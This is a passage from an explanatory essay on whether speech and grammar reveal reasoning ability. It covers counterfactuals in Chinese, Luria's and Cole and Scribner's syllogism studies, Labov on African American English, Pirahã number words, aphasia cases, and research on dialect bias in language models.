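The older Chinese speakers were, however, more likely than the other groups to think that Bier had led European philosophers to notice the relationships. They did not differ from the others on whether Chinese philosophers had influenced him, which is hard to explain if they could not reason counterfactually. Part of the contrast could also come from the wording, since the statement about Chinese influence was negative ("Bier was not influenced by Chinese philosophers") and the other was positive, in addition to their different places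 in the chain.

Bassetti argues that a difference between the languages cannot account for this result, because the young Chinese speakers read the same Chinese text and did not show it. But the young speakers had studied English for years, and Bloom had made an exception for such speakers in 1984. They had also had a more Westernized education and more practice at this kind of test. Comparing the generations cannot show which of these differences mattered. Bassetti ultimately treats the results as compatible with both Bloom's linguistic explanation and Lardiere's cultural one.

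A second experiment tested the effect of the story's language more directly. Sixty Chinese undergraduates read the story, half of them in Chinese and half in English, and the language made no detectable difference to their ratings. By Bloom's standard they did extremely well, choosing "false" for the remote outcome more often than any group in the first experiment, including the native English speakers.

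This doesn't quite refute Bloom's result with bilingual adults, because the students took the test in a classroom with their English teacher. Chinese textbooks teach that both halves of an English counterfactual describe things that did not happen. One explains "If you had come here earlier, we would have finished the work now" as meaning that you did not come early and the work is not finished. Students who learned this rule for exams may also apply it to a Chinese story, in which case their answers reflect what they learned at school more than how they reason.

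### How readers explained their answers

The clearest differences appeared when Bassetti asked participants to explain their ratings. English speakers tended to write as though the answer was obvious. One explanation read, in full, "He could not speak Chinese!" On average, each English speaker mentioned twice that the outcomes had not happened, while Chinese speakers rarely mentioned it.

The Chinese speakers wrote longer explanations than the English speakers, drew on more kinds of evidence and said more about probability. Together they used 13 different expressions for a low probability, while the English speakers used hardly any. Nine percent of the Chinese speakers, but none of the English speakers, suggested another way Bier might have learned about Chinese philosophy. One imagined him looking at the pictures in a Chinese book, guessing its subject and asking someone to explain the text.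 Eight young Chinese speakers and only one English speaker pointed out that Bier did not strictly need to read Chinese for the outcomes to occur.

A few older Chinese participants relied on other clues. Two took the word for "unfortunately" as a sign that Bier had missed his chance. Two others asked why anyone would tell a story about him if he had achieved nothing. About a quarter of the young Chinese speakers said that *ruguo*, the ordinary word for "if", showed that the events had not happened. They were right about this story, but *ruguo* also introduces conditions that may well be true.

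These explanations fit the idea that Chinese readers combine several weaker cues where English readers rely on the verb. They are less useful as evidence about the reasoning itself, because people can reach an answer one way and justify it another, and a longer answer may reflect what someone has learned to regard as a proper explanation. Bassetti acknowledges that the Chinese speakers may prefer more complex answers on any subject.

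When Chinese students read the story in English, their explanations fell between the two patterns. They wrote at length, as the other Chinese participants had, but they denied the remote outcome about twice as often as those who read the story in Chinese. Sixteen percent mentioned the subjunctive, a term native English speakers rarely use. So the wording of a text may affect how readers justify an inference even when it doesn't change the inference.

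### Noticing that a condition is false

Answering a question about a counterfactual takes at least two steps. The reader has to recognize that the condition is contrary to fact, and then work out what would have followed. Bloom's theory is about the reasoning in the second step, but a missing marker could cause trouble in the first.

Gentner and Yeh (2005), in *Reasoning Counterfactually in Chinese*, compared conditionals that differed in how easily a reader could recognize them as counterfactual. Some contradicted common knowledge, such as the supposition that nobody had ever discovered antibiotics. Others depended on facts about a particular situation, such as whether Michael had gone out with his girlfriend. English speakers were more accurate than Chinese speakers only when detecting the counterfactual required specific information from the context.

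A general difficulty with counterfactual reasoning would be expected to cause errors with the antibiotics too. The result fits better with a difficulty in recognizing that a sentence is counterfactual. Everyone knows that antibiotics exist, but a reader has to remember what Michael did, and English grammar provides a reminder that a Chinese sentence may leave out. There is good evidence that Chinese speakers reason competently when a sentence contains a strong counterfactual marker. Bassetti describes counterfactual reasoning with *yaobushi* as well documented among Chinese speakers, and Hsu's *Linking counterfactuality with theory of mind* adds data from elementary school children and teenagers.

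The Bier story states outright that Bier could not read Chinese, so readers should have little trouble recognizing the condition as false. But they have to remember that fact through a long series of outcomes. In the English version, "would have" helps them remember, while the Chinese version gives them less help. That could make the story harder to follow in Chinese without making it harder for Chinese speakers to think through an alternative of their own.

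An experiment published in 2023 used ratings instead of comprehension questions. The researchers asked 300 middle school teachers in Xinjiang, all native Mandarin speakers, to rate the acceptability of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, and 262 completed the task. Some sentences began with a true condition, such as dogs having legs, and others with a false one, such as fish having legs. Half of the sentences used the standard pair *ruguo ... jiu* ("if ... then"), and half used the ungrammatical pair *ruguo ... suoyi* ("if ... so").

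| Construction | Mean rating, true condition | Mean rating, false condition |
|---|---|---|
| *ruguo ... jiu* | 4.27 | 3.51 |
| *ruguo ... suoyi* | 4.04 | 3.38 |

The researchers reasoned that the point of a counterfactual is to suppose something false. If *ruguo ... jiu* readily brought counterfactuals to mind, the sentences about fish should sound better than those about dogs. But the teachers preferred the sentences about dogs. The researchers concluded that Chinese speakers may represent counterfactuals less explicitly and find them harder to process, though they did not claim that Chinese speakers cannot think counterfactually.

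But *ruguo ... jiu* is also the standard way to express an ordinary conditional, like "if the weather is good, we can climb a mountain". Such conditionals received an average rating of 5.16. Since Chinese verbs have no tense endings, a teacher could read the condition about dogs as "if dogs have legs", and would then have no reason to object that dogs do have legs. On that reading, the condition about fish is the odd one. The preference for true conditions is therefore evidence of how people interpret this construction, but very little evidence of how they reason once they know that a condition is counterfactual.

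The results for the ungrammatical sentences support the same conclusion. The preference for true conditions was about 0.8 points with *jiu* and 0.7 points with *suoyi*, and the analysis showed no sign that it depended on the construction. The teachers may just have disliked sentences with false conditions, such as fish having legs.

The experiment also had no comparison group, which the researchers list as a limitation. They expected English speakers to find a true condition odd in a counterfactual sentence, but did not test any. Even a clear difference between the groups would have needed careful interpretation, because the English "if fish had legs" contains a counterfactual marker and the Chinese sentence does not. To compare reasoning, the researchers would have had to make sure that both groups understood the condition as contrary to fact.

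### From rare phrases to missing thoughts

Besides his experiments, Bloom cited a lack of counterfactuals in contemporary Chinese writing, according to the philosopher Kuang-ming Wu in *Counterfactuals, Universals and Chinese Thinking* (1989). This argument depends heavily on what the reader counts as a counterfactual, since a search for an equivalent of English "would have" misses those that rely on an adverb or on context. Even an accurate count would show only how often writers use counterfactuals.

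The philosophers Hall and Ames applied a similar argument to classical Chinese thought. As *Abstract Theorizing and Language* recounts, they conceded that Bloom may have overstated his case, since classical Chinese could express counterfactuals. But they thought it mattered that Chinese philosophers seldom used counterfactuals in argument. They concluded that if ethics always involves reflection and conscious judgment among alternatives, it has no important place in classical Chinese philosophy.

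This conclusion wouldn't follow even if the constructions were rare. A person deciding whether to accept a post or stay at home is comparing two things that could still happen, and can do so with ordinary conditionals or none. People use counterfactuals mostly afterward, when they wonder how the other choice would have turned out. Classical writers could express this thought too. Jiang cites examples collected by the sinologist Christoph Harbsmeier, including phrases that mean "if your highness had not left" and "had it not been for the Prince's words".

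Evidence from everyday thinking offers little support for a general difference. Bassetti cites studies that found no difference between Chinese and American participants in their counterfactual regrets, or in the age at which children begin to think counterfactually. Regret is a useful case because participants don't have to follow a story about an eighteenth-century philosopher. Someone who wishes she had watered the garden already knows that she didn't, so she doesn't need a grammatical marker to understand that.

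These findings leave room for Bloom's more modest claim about effort. Two people can reach the same conclusion while one works harder for it, and neither regrets nor multiple-choice answers would necessarily reveal the difference. A 2018 study by Liu found that Chinese speakers' English proficiency may be related to how quickly they process counterfactual sentences in Chinese. If the relationship holds up, it would be the kind of effect Bloom predicted, though people who are good at English may also be faster readers in general. A better test would time the same people on ordinary and counterfactual sentences, after checking that they knew which conditions were false. If those with little English slowed down more than the others only on the counterfactuals, general reading speed probably wouldn't explain the difference.

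## Have other judgments of reasoning from speech held up?

Some readers of the Bier story scored badly because they would not accept its premise, and Lardiere's Arabic-speaking participants refused to engage with counterfactual tasks at all. Fifty years before Bloom's book, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria met the same kind of refusal among Central Asian villagers and treated it as evidence of how they reasoned.

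### Bears that nobody had seen

Luria and his team worked in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 1931 and 1932, according to *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes among the Peoples* (Khan, 2014). The Soviet government was collectivizing farms and opening schools there, so Luria could compare illiterate villagers with neighbors who had a little schooling or helped run a collective farm. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria explains that he avoided standard tests because strangers asking odd questions might have made people suspicious. His team held long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced tasks that resembled local riddles.

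Some of these tasks were syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises (statements taken as given). In the best-known one, the premises were that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. The question was what color the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the problem, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. When pressed to go by the interviewer's words, he said that people could believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but that he had never seen one himself and so couldn't say. A young Uzbek who was listening said, "From your words it means that bears there are white." The villager replied that he said what he knew "and nothing beyond that."

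Luria thought participants without schooling reasoned very well about matters that directly concerned them, but had not learned to draw inferences from syllogisms. They distrusted premises from outside their own experience and did not treat them as universal, so they saw the problem as separate statements. Participants with even a little education drew the expected conclusion immediately.

But the villager's refusal is a decent argument. People can speak only about what they have seen, he has not seen these bears, so he cannot speak about them. He applied a general rule to a particular case, as the bear problem requires, but he chose the rule himself.

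The American psychologists Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner noticed the same thing in interviews with elders of the Kpelle, a people of Liberia. In one problem, the Town Chief gets vexed if Flumo or Yakpalo drinks cane juice, and Yakpalo is drinking some. An elder said that the chief was not vexed. He explained that Flumo makes trouble when he drinks, but Yakpalo goes home and sleeps, and people do not get vexed with a man like that. In *Culture and Thought* (1974), Cole and Scribner rewrite his answer as a valid argument from new premises, though it is an error under the scoring key.

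Some wrong answers have no sound argument behind them. When Luria asked people to repeat the problems, one person turned "Precious metals do not rust" into its opposite. In a later study in Liberia, Scribner asked participants to recall each problem after answering it, and again as soon as the interviewer had reread it. The second attempt was often no better than the first. One participant heard that a chief's brother had given either a goat or a chicken, and that he had not given a goat. Both times, the participant left out the fact about the goat, without which the answer cannot be deduced. A wrong answer can therefore come from losing a premise, rejecting it, or being unable to see what follows, and only the last would support a claim that the person cannot reason.

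### Was it reading or school?

Later studies have repeatedly found the difference Luria saw. Kpelle adults without schooling answered 33% of one set of problems correctly, often for the wrong reason, while high school students answered 90% correctly. Children aged 10 to 14 who had never attended school responded like the unschooled adults, and children who had reached third grade responded more like the high school students.

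People usually learn to read at school, but the Vai, another Liberian people, have their own script, which they pass on without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, tested more than 700 Vai adults. Those with more years of school did better on reasoning tasks, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read. Kurvers (2017), in *Situated learning and logic*, compares results from six studies, beginning with Luria's. Adults who could not read answered from the premises between 14% and 30% of the time. In the Vai study, readers of the Vai script did so 29% of the time, and adults who had learned to read at school did so 50% of the time. In the other studies, literate adults did so between 66% and 100% of the time.

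So something about school matters more than literacy itself. School might teach people to deduce, or it might teach them that it is polite to pretend to believe a stranger who asks a question like this. The bear problem alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce the same answers.

In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) varied how they introduced premises to illiterate adults who had never been to school and adults with limited schooling. Each problem contained a premise that was either unfamiliar to the participants or contrary to their everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the researchers told them to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises.

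Both prompts require the same inference, and setting the problem on a distant planet gives no hint about how to make it, so someone who lacked the ability should have failed with the planet prompt too. The planet prompt does change what a speaker commits to by answering. A villager who says that the bears on Novaya Zemlya are white is vouching for a fact about a real island on a stranger's word. Nobody has been to the planet, so there is nothing to vouch for, and the question can only be about what follows from the premises. A participant could still get some answers right by repeating a word from the first premise, but that would not explain the justifications.

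Younger participants seem to respond similarly. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) reports that a make-believe presentation eliminated the difference between five-year-olds who went to school and those who never had.

This evidence cannot show what a particular villager could do in 1931, but some of Luria's own interviews support the same conclusion. Villagers who at first would not say whether cotton grows in cold, damp England eventually conceded that, going by his words, it could not.

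A refusal is weak evidence that someone cannot reason from the premises, because people who can often refuse too. Suppose that 80% of unschooled adults who can draw the conclusion would still answer from experience, roughly the rate in the studies Kurvers compares, and that everyone who cannot draw it would do the same. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then 0.8. A listener who initially gave the villager a 50% chance of being able to reason from the premises should lower that to about 44% after a refusal.

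### A strange box and an awkward choice

Deduction from spoken premises is a narrow test, and Cole and Scribner also describe one that required much less language. It used a metal box with three panels. Pressing a button in one panel produced a marble, a button in another produced a ball bearing, and putting the marble into the middle panel produced a piece of candy. Participants learned these facts separately and then had to combine them to get the candy. Only 8% of unschooled Kpelle adults did so without help. Many participants seemed frightened of the box, and some spent a long time playing with its screws.

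The researchers then built a version from familiar objects. Participants learned which of two matchboxes held which key, and which key opened a locked box with candy inside. In this version, 70% to 80% solved the problem without help. But everyone already knew that keys open locks, which may have supplied half of the answer. The researchers therefore mixed the two versions and tested a new set of children. These children did best when they took keys from matchboxes and put them into the strange metal box. When they had to start with the strange box, they did no better than participants had on the first version. The participants could link the two steps, but the unfamiliar apparatus made it hard to begin.

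Another study replaced the syllogism with a folk tale. Two suitors threaten to kill a man unless he gives his daughter to one of them and takes that suitor's gifts. One suitor tells him he must take "money and sickness", and the other "money or sickness". The second offer is better because he can take the money alone. American college students and Kpelle participants gave the same percentage of wrong answers across several versions of the tale. The Americans gave more correct answers because a fifth of the Kpelle replies were irrelevant. Nearly all the irrelevant replies came when both choices were bad. One participant replied that he would rather die than accept either suitor. An examiner who counted only correct answers would score that reply as a failure to understand "and" and "or".

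Luria's observation has held up well, and so has the part of his explanation that cites distrust of the premises. The conclusion that unschooled people cannot make the inference has not held up. Cole and Scribner found no evidence that traditional people use a different kind of logic.

### Grammar taken for logic

In Britain and the United States, people made similar judgments about children from poor families, often citing how the children put sentences together as evidence. The British sociologist Basil Bernstein gave the debate much of its vocabulary in the papers he collected in *Class, Codes and Control* (1971). He distinguished a restricted code, in which speakers leave a good deal unsaid because they expect listeners to know the background, from an elaborated code, in which speakers spell it out.

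His colleague Peter Hawkins illustrated the difference with two invented versions of a story, based on how five-year-olds had described a set of pictures. In one, three boys are playing football and one of them kicks the ball through a window. In the other, "they" are playing and "he" kicks it "through there". A listener needs the pictures to follow the second version, but in both versions the window breaks because a boy kicks the ball through it.

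Bernstein thought that middle-class children were more likely to use the elaborated code when a school task called for it. He thought the difference lay in how children used language in particular situations, not in whether they had the words or the grammatical rules. He also objected to programs of "compensatory education", because the name implied that the child lacked something. However, he had been less careful in some of his early papers, where he linked working-class speech with a low level of conceptualization. One of his own early findings is evidence against that link. Working-class teenage boys scored much lower on a vocabulary test than on a test of reasoning with visual patterns, so their vocabulary was a poor guide to their reasoning.

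The American educational psychologists Carl Bereiter and Siegfried Engelmann went much further in *Teaching Disadvantaged Children in the Preschool* (1966). They argued that poor children, many of them Black, arrived at preschool without a language adequate for learning and reasoning, and that teachers should proceed almost as though the children had no language. This became known as the verbal deprivation thesis. Their remedy included drilling children to answer in full sentences, so a child asked where the squirrel was had to say "The squirrel is in the tree", not "In the tree".

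The linguist William Labov, who had spent several years recording Black children and teenagers in Harlem, attacked the thesis in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969). He argued that differences between dialects are social conventions, and that teaching standard forms is not teaching logic. Most adults would answer "In the tree," and a child who says it has plainly understood the question.

Bereiter had also cited "They mine" as an example of badly connected words. But speakers of African American English omit "is" and "are" by rule. They can leave these verbs out only where Standard English can contract them, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2021 Bulletin* (2021). Standard English allows "she's tired" but not "I know how tired she's", so speakers of African American English can say "she tired" but not "I know how tired she". A child who omits the verb this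 way is following a fairly intricate rule, and the omission is not evidence that part of the thought is missing.

Labov's team also asked boys to repeat sentences. Several of them heard "I asked Alvin if he knows how to play basketball" and immediately said "I ax Alvin do he know how to play basketball". A listener checking for the word "if" would record an error, but the boys could not have turned the first sentence into the second without understanding it.

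### Leon and Larry

Much of the evidence for verbal deprivation came from interviews in which children hardly spoke. In one that Labov describes, a friendly white adult put a toy in front of a Black boy at school and asked him to say everything he could about it. The boy said a few words, with silences of up to 20 seconds between them. Labov thought a child in that position had good reason to say little, because anything he said might count against him.

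Clarence Robins, a Black interviewer who knew the neighborhood, also got very little out of an eight-year-old called Leon, so the interviewer's race was not the whole problem. For the next session, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor, and brought up rude words and forbidden topics. Leon and his friend talked eagerly and competed to be heard. Robins changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. But Leon could already talk this way at the time of the first session, so that session had measured what he was willing to say to an adult asking questions.

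Talking a lot isn't the same as reasoning well, and for that Labov turned to Larry, a 15-year-old gang member whose speech was strongly nonstandard. Larry said that good people don't go to heaven, and that a person's spirit goes to hell either way. Asked why, he said that he had seen gods of every color and that nobody really knows there is a God. He added that you can't go to heaven because there isn't one to go to. Labov set the argument out in steps:

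1. Everyone has a different idea of what God is like.
2. So nobody really knows that God exists.
3. If there is a heaven, God made it.
4. If God does not exist, he cannot have made it.
5. So heaven does not exist.
6. Nobody can go to a place that does not exist.
7. So you cannot go to heaven.

The interviewer then asked Larry to suppose that there is a god and to say what color he is. Larry answered that God is white, because white people have everything and Black people have nothing, and no Black god would have arranged things that way. Although his answer contains no "if" or "would", it resembles the detective's argument about the muddy footprints. If God were Black, the world would look different, and it doesn't. Larry also accepts, for the sake of argument, a premise he has just rejected, something the villager who had never seen a white bear would not do.

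Labov's reading drew objections from the linguist John Honey in *The Language Trap* (1983) and the philosopher David Cooper in *Labov, Larry and Charles* (1984), among others. Labov supplied much of the logic himself, including steps 3 and 4, which Larry never states. A generous reader can repair almost any speech in this way. The argument is also invalid, because step 2 is only that nobody knows whether God exists, while step 5 requires that God not exist. And if there is no heaven because there is no God to make it, there should be no hell either, so Larry's spirit could go to neither.

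Labov was less generous to his other example, Charles M., a college-educated Black man. He found Charles's careful answer about dreams and witchcraft wordy and vague. But Labov compared two speakers on two different subjects, and chose the speakers and subjects himself, so his comparison can't show which style goes with better reasoning.

These weaknesses matter less for the claim that Labov most needed to refute, that the dialect made logical argument impossible. One clear argument in the dialect is enough to refute it, and Larry's answer about God's color is one, even for a reader who finds his theology weak. New Learning Online's *Labov on African-American English Vernacular* quotes Labov's broader claim that Black children in poor city districts "use the same logic as anyone else who learns to speak and understand English", which needs more evidence. Larry, a witty 15-year-old, is poor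 evidence of what preschool children can do, and Labov did not give him or the younger children an independent test of reasoning. The grammatical evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on a talented speaker. Speakers leave out "is" because people in their neighborhood do, whatever their level of ability.

### Language models that judge by dialect

People still judge speakers this way, and so do language models trained on human writing. A language model is a computer system trained to predict text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King tested several models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024).

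Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from the 1960s in which listeners rate the speakers of two languages or dialects without knowing that they are the same person. They gave language models short texts in African American English and versions of the same texts in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. One pair was "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

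The models linked the African American English versions with adjectives such as "stupid", "lazy" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since the 1930s. Yet when the researchers asked explicitly about Black people, some of the same models chose mostly favorable adjectives. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of defendants whose text was in African American English and 62% of the others.

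The paired texts meant the same thing, so their content gave no reason to think one writer less intelligent than the other. The models relied on form, and they presumably learned to associate the dialect with lower intelligence from people's writing about its speakers, or from where the dialect tends to appear. The result is therefore evidence of a prejudice in the training text. It does not show that the dialect predicts poor reasoning, since nobody tested the writers' reasoning.

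Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and other colleagues extended the approach to German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). The models again associated dialect speakers with negative traits. But telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect did. In the American study, the bias had not appeared when the researchers named the group. One possible reason for the difference is that developers have worked harder to suppress open prejudice against Black Americans than against Bavarians. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

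### Matching without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, provide the best case for an effect of missing words. The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) that their language had number words only for roughly one, roughly two and many. He laid out small objects, such as batteries, and asked Pirahã adults to lay out the same number. They did well with two or three objects, but their answers became more approximate as the number grew.

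Their errors looked like those of people estimating, with a spread of about 15% of the number shown, whatever the number. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a person would give the exact answer about 90% of the time for two objects, 60% for four and 32% for eight. Gordon took this as a rare case in which speakers lack certain concepts because their language lacks the words for them.

Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson returned to the question in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008) and first found that the vocabulary was even smaller than Gordon had thought. When they started with ten spools of thread and took them away one at a time, speakers used the supposed word for "one" for as many as six spools. The word seems to mean something like "few", and the language has no word for any exact number.

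They then repeated Gordon's matching tasks, using spools and balloons, and the results depended on what each task required:

| Task | What the participant saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match | A line of spools, still in view | Almost perfect |
| Uneven match | Spools in irregular groups, still in view | Almost perfect |
| Orthogonal match | A line of spools running away from the participant, to match with a line running across | Approximate |
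| Hidden match | A line of spools that the researcher then covered | Approximate |
| Nuts in a can | Objects dropped one at a time into a can | Approximate |

Someone who can see the spools can match them exactly without using a number, by putting a balloon beside each spool until none is left over. This works however many spools there are, but she has to understand that two sets can match exactly and that one extra balloon spoils the match. A people without the idea of exact quantity would have no reason to match the sets so carefully.

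Once the researcher covers the spools, the participant can no longer pair balloons with them and has to remember exactly how many there were. English speakers can do this by remembering the word "seven". Without a number word, she has to rely on a visual impression, which is reliable for two or three objects and increasingly rough for more. In the orthogonal match, the objects stay visible but are harder to pair because they aren't side by side, so a number word would help there too. Frank and colleagues therefore describe number words as a technology for keeping track of exact quantities across time, space and changes in how people perceive them.

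The near-perfect matching has been disputed. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora, in *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012), repeated the one-to-one task and found errors above three, as Gordon had. They point out that Madora had earlier tried to teach invented number words in the village where Frank and colleagues worked. If those lessons explain the difference, people may need practice with number words or matching to match quantities accurately, even when everything stays in view. Both teams found errors when participants had to remember a quantity, so the disagreement does not weaken the case that number words aid memory.

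This explanation also has support from people who can count. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (2012), Frank and other colleagues had English speakers keep track of quantities while doing a demanding verbal task. The English speakers could no longer rely on number words, so they estimated, as the Pirahã had. A nonverbal task of similar difficulty did not have this effect. Differences in schooling or culture could explain the contrast between the Pirahã and Americans, but not why the same Americans did worse during the verbal task.

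A Pirahã speaker who loses track of seven nuts in a can has no exact number words to count with, much as an English speaker can't use theirs while repeating someone else's words. Bloom thought a counterfactual marker might save effort in a similar way. But Mandarin speakers, who have no "would have", can express a counterfactual with *yaobushi* or an adverb, or leave it to context, while Pirahã speakers have no way to say "exactly seven".

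## Can grammar and reasoning come apart in one person?

Comparisons between peoples, such as the Pirahã and Americans or the two groups who read the Bier story, mix the effects of language with those of schooling and culture. Testing grammar and reasoning in the same person avoids much of this problem.

Neuropsychologists, who study thinking in people with brain damage, look for dissociations, in which a person has one ability but lacks another. If a man can no longer tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" but can still work out why a car hit a tree, reasoning about causes does not require working grammar. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, compares looking for such patients to looking for white ravens, because a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black.

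A person with good grammar who reasons poorly would refute the claim that good grammar ensures good reasoning. Researchers like to have the opposite case too, a person with poor grammar who reasons well, because either case alone could mean that one of the two tests was easier. Even together, the cases show only that inferring reasoning from speech can fail, not how often it does.

### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

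S.A., a retired police officer, lost most of his language when an infection damaged the left side of his brain. He had severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage that heavily affects grammar. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described his case in 2000, in a paper that Adams quotes at length. S.A. could not express a proposition in speech or writing, match sentences to pictures or identify the meanings of verbs.

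Varley and Siegal showed him pictures of events, each with three possible causes. For a car that had crashed into a tree, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. After three practice cards with the printed word "Why?", he pointed to the likely cause on 15 more and performed normally. He also scored at the 84th percentile on Picture Arrangement, a standard intelligence subtest that involves putting pictures in order to tell a sensible story.

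Neither task requires working out what would have happened otherwise. A person can choose the drink by knowing that drunk drivers hit things, without imagining how the same drive would have gone if the driver had been sober.

S.A. also had to work out what somebody else would wrongly believe. The researchers showed him a container with something unexpected in it, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think it held. To ask this without relying on grammar, they first taught him what two cards meant. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them beside a card with the word "really". His answers about the containers were well above chance, though not perfect. Another man with severe aphasia, M.R., got five out of five on questions of this kind.

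Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, looked for problems outside language that depend on structure as sentences do. The two sentences about the lion contain the same words, and only the order shows who died. Similarly, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers, but the order changes the answer. S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia, S.O. and P.R., matched sentences to pictures and did arithmetic on paper.

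| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Brackets are the closest equivalent in arithmetic to one clause inside another. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The three men made that kind of mistake only seven times in 192 problems, so most of their errors were presumably ordinary slips in calculation. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O., who could not build a phrase, had to write larger and larger numbers without reaching 3, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997, 2.999 and so on.

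Silent counting in words is an unlikely explanation. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, yet he could add and subtract three-digit numbers. He and the others could still use written digits, which gave them a way to keep track of exact quantities. The Pirahã have neither digits nor exact number words.

### What the patients may have kept

The men had to understand what the researchers wanted, and Adams worries that they used some remaining English to do it. When he asked Varley, she replied that getting the questions across had taken a lot of gesturing and drawing. Adams takes this as a sign that the men lacked normal command of English, but he still thinks they might have represented a question in linguistic form once they understood it.

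Knowledge of grammar can also survive in people who have trouble using it. Wilson and Saygın, in *Grammaticality Judgment in Aphasia*, note that in earlier studies people with aphasia typically judged whether a sentence was grammatical better than they understood sentences. S.O. shows the same pattern. He judged 35 of 40 written sentences correctly but scored only 32 on the spoken sentences. Someone guessing would score that low only about once in 5,000 attempts, so something in the sentences may have led him to choose the wrong picture. S.A. and P.R. make the stronger case for reasoning without grammar, because they scored 26 and 21 out of 40 on the grammaticality test, where guessing gives 20, and neither was reliably better than chance.

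By contrast, a larger study, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015), concludes that language supports complex reasoning. The researchers compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients without aphasia. On Picture Arrangement, the test on which S.A. had done so well, those with aphasia earned an average of 35% of the points and the others earned 61%. On Picture Completion, which asks people to point out what is missing from a drawing and requires less reasoning, the averages were 49% and 69%. The Picture Completion gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area.

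Their figures are less clear-cut than this conclusion. A gap of 26 points is not very different from a gap of 20. By the test's norms, more of the people with aphasia were impaired on Picture Completion (7 of 37) than on Picture Arrangement (5 of 37). The damaged area was also, on average, more than four times as large in the people with aphasia, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a big difference. Going by the Picture Arrangement cut-off alone, a listener who assumed that all 37 were poor reasoners would have been wrong about 32 of them.

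Baldo and colleagues found a clearer relationship with a card-sorting task. Participants had to work out a sorting rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect", then notice when the examiner changed it. People with aphasia worked out 2.6 of 6 rules on average, and other stroke patients 4.4. Scores correlated with how well people understood speech, but not with how fluently they spoke. Judging these patients by their fluency would have ranked some of them in the wrong order, because some of the worst scores came from people with Wernicke's aphasia, who typically speak easily but understand little.

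Inner speech could explain why language helps with reasoning without being necessary for it. Baldo and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating nonsense syllables impaired healthy adults' problem solving much more than tapping a rhythm did. Similarly, the Americans in the earlier experiment could only estimate quantities while doing a verbal task. Talking a problem through helps people who can do it, but S.A. solved a number of problems without it.

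### Brains that have lost nothing

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, combine the evidence from patients with functional magnetic resonance imaging of healthy people, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Researchers first locate each person's language network, the areas that are more active when the person reads or hears sentences than during a similar task without language, such as reading made-up words. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing, and to both sentence structure and word meaning. The researchers then measure activity in the same areas while the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems, reads computer code or thinks about what someone else believes. The language areas show little activity during these tasks, while other networks become active.

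Some earlier imaging studies had found activity in language areas, including Broca's area, a region long associated with speech, during calculation. Fedorenko and colleagues think much of the confusion over Broca's area comes from defining brain areas by their anatomy instead of by what they do. Parts of the language network lie very close to areas that respond to demanding tasks of all kinds, so a researcher who doesn't locate the language network in each person can easily mistake one for the other.

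They conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought that anyone has tested. Their examples include formal logic, causal reasoning and reasoning about other people's beliefs, but not counterfactual reasoning as such, so applying the conclusion to the gardener's case is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable because counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of causes, but nobody in these studies had to say, or point to, what a garden would have looked like after a different summer.

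In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues, partly from Chomsky's later theory of grammar, that language creates thoughts, that its function is not to express them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Language may create some thoughts, but it is difficult to extend this claim to the ones S.A. had when he put the pictures in order.

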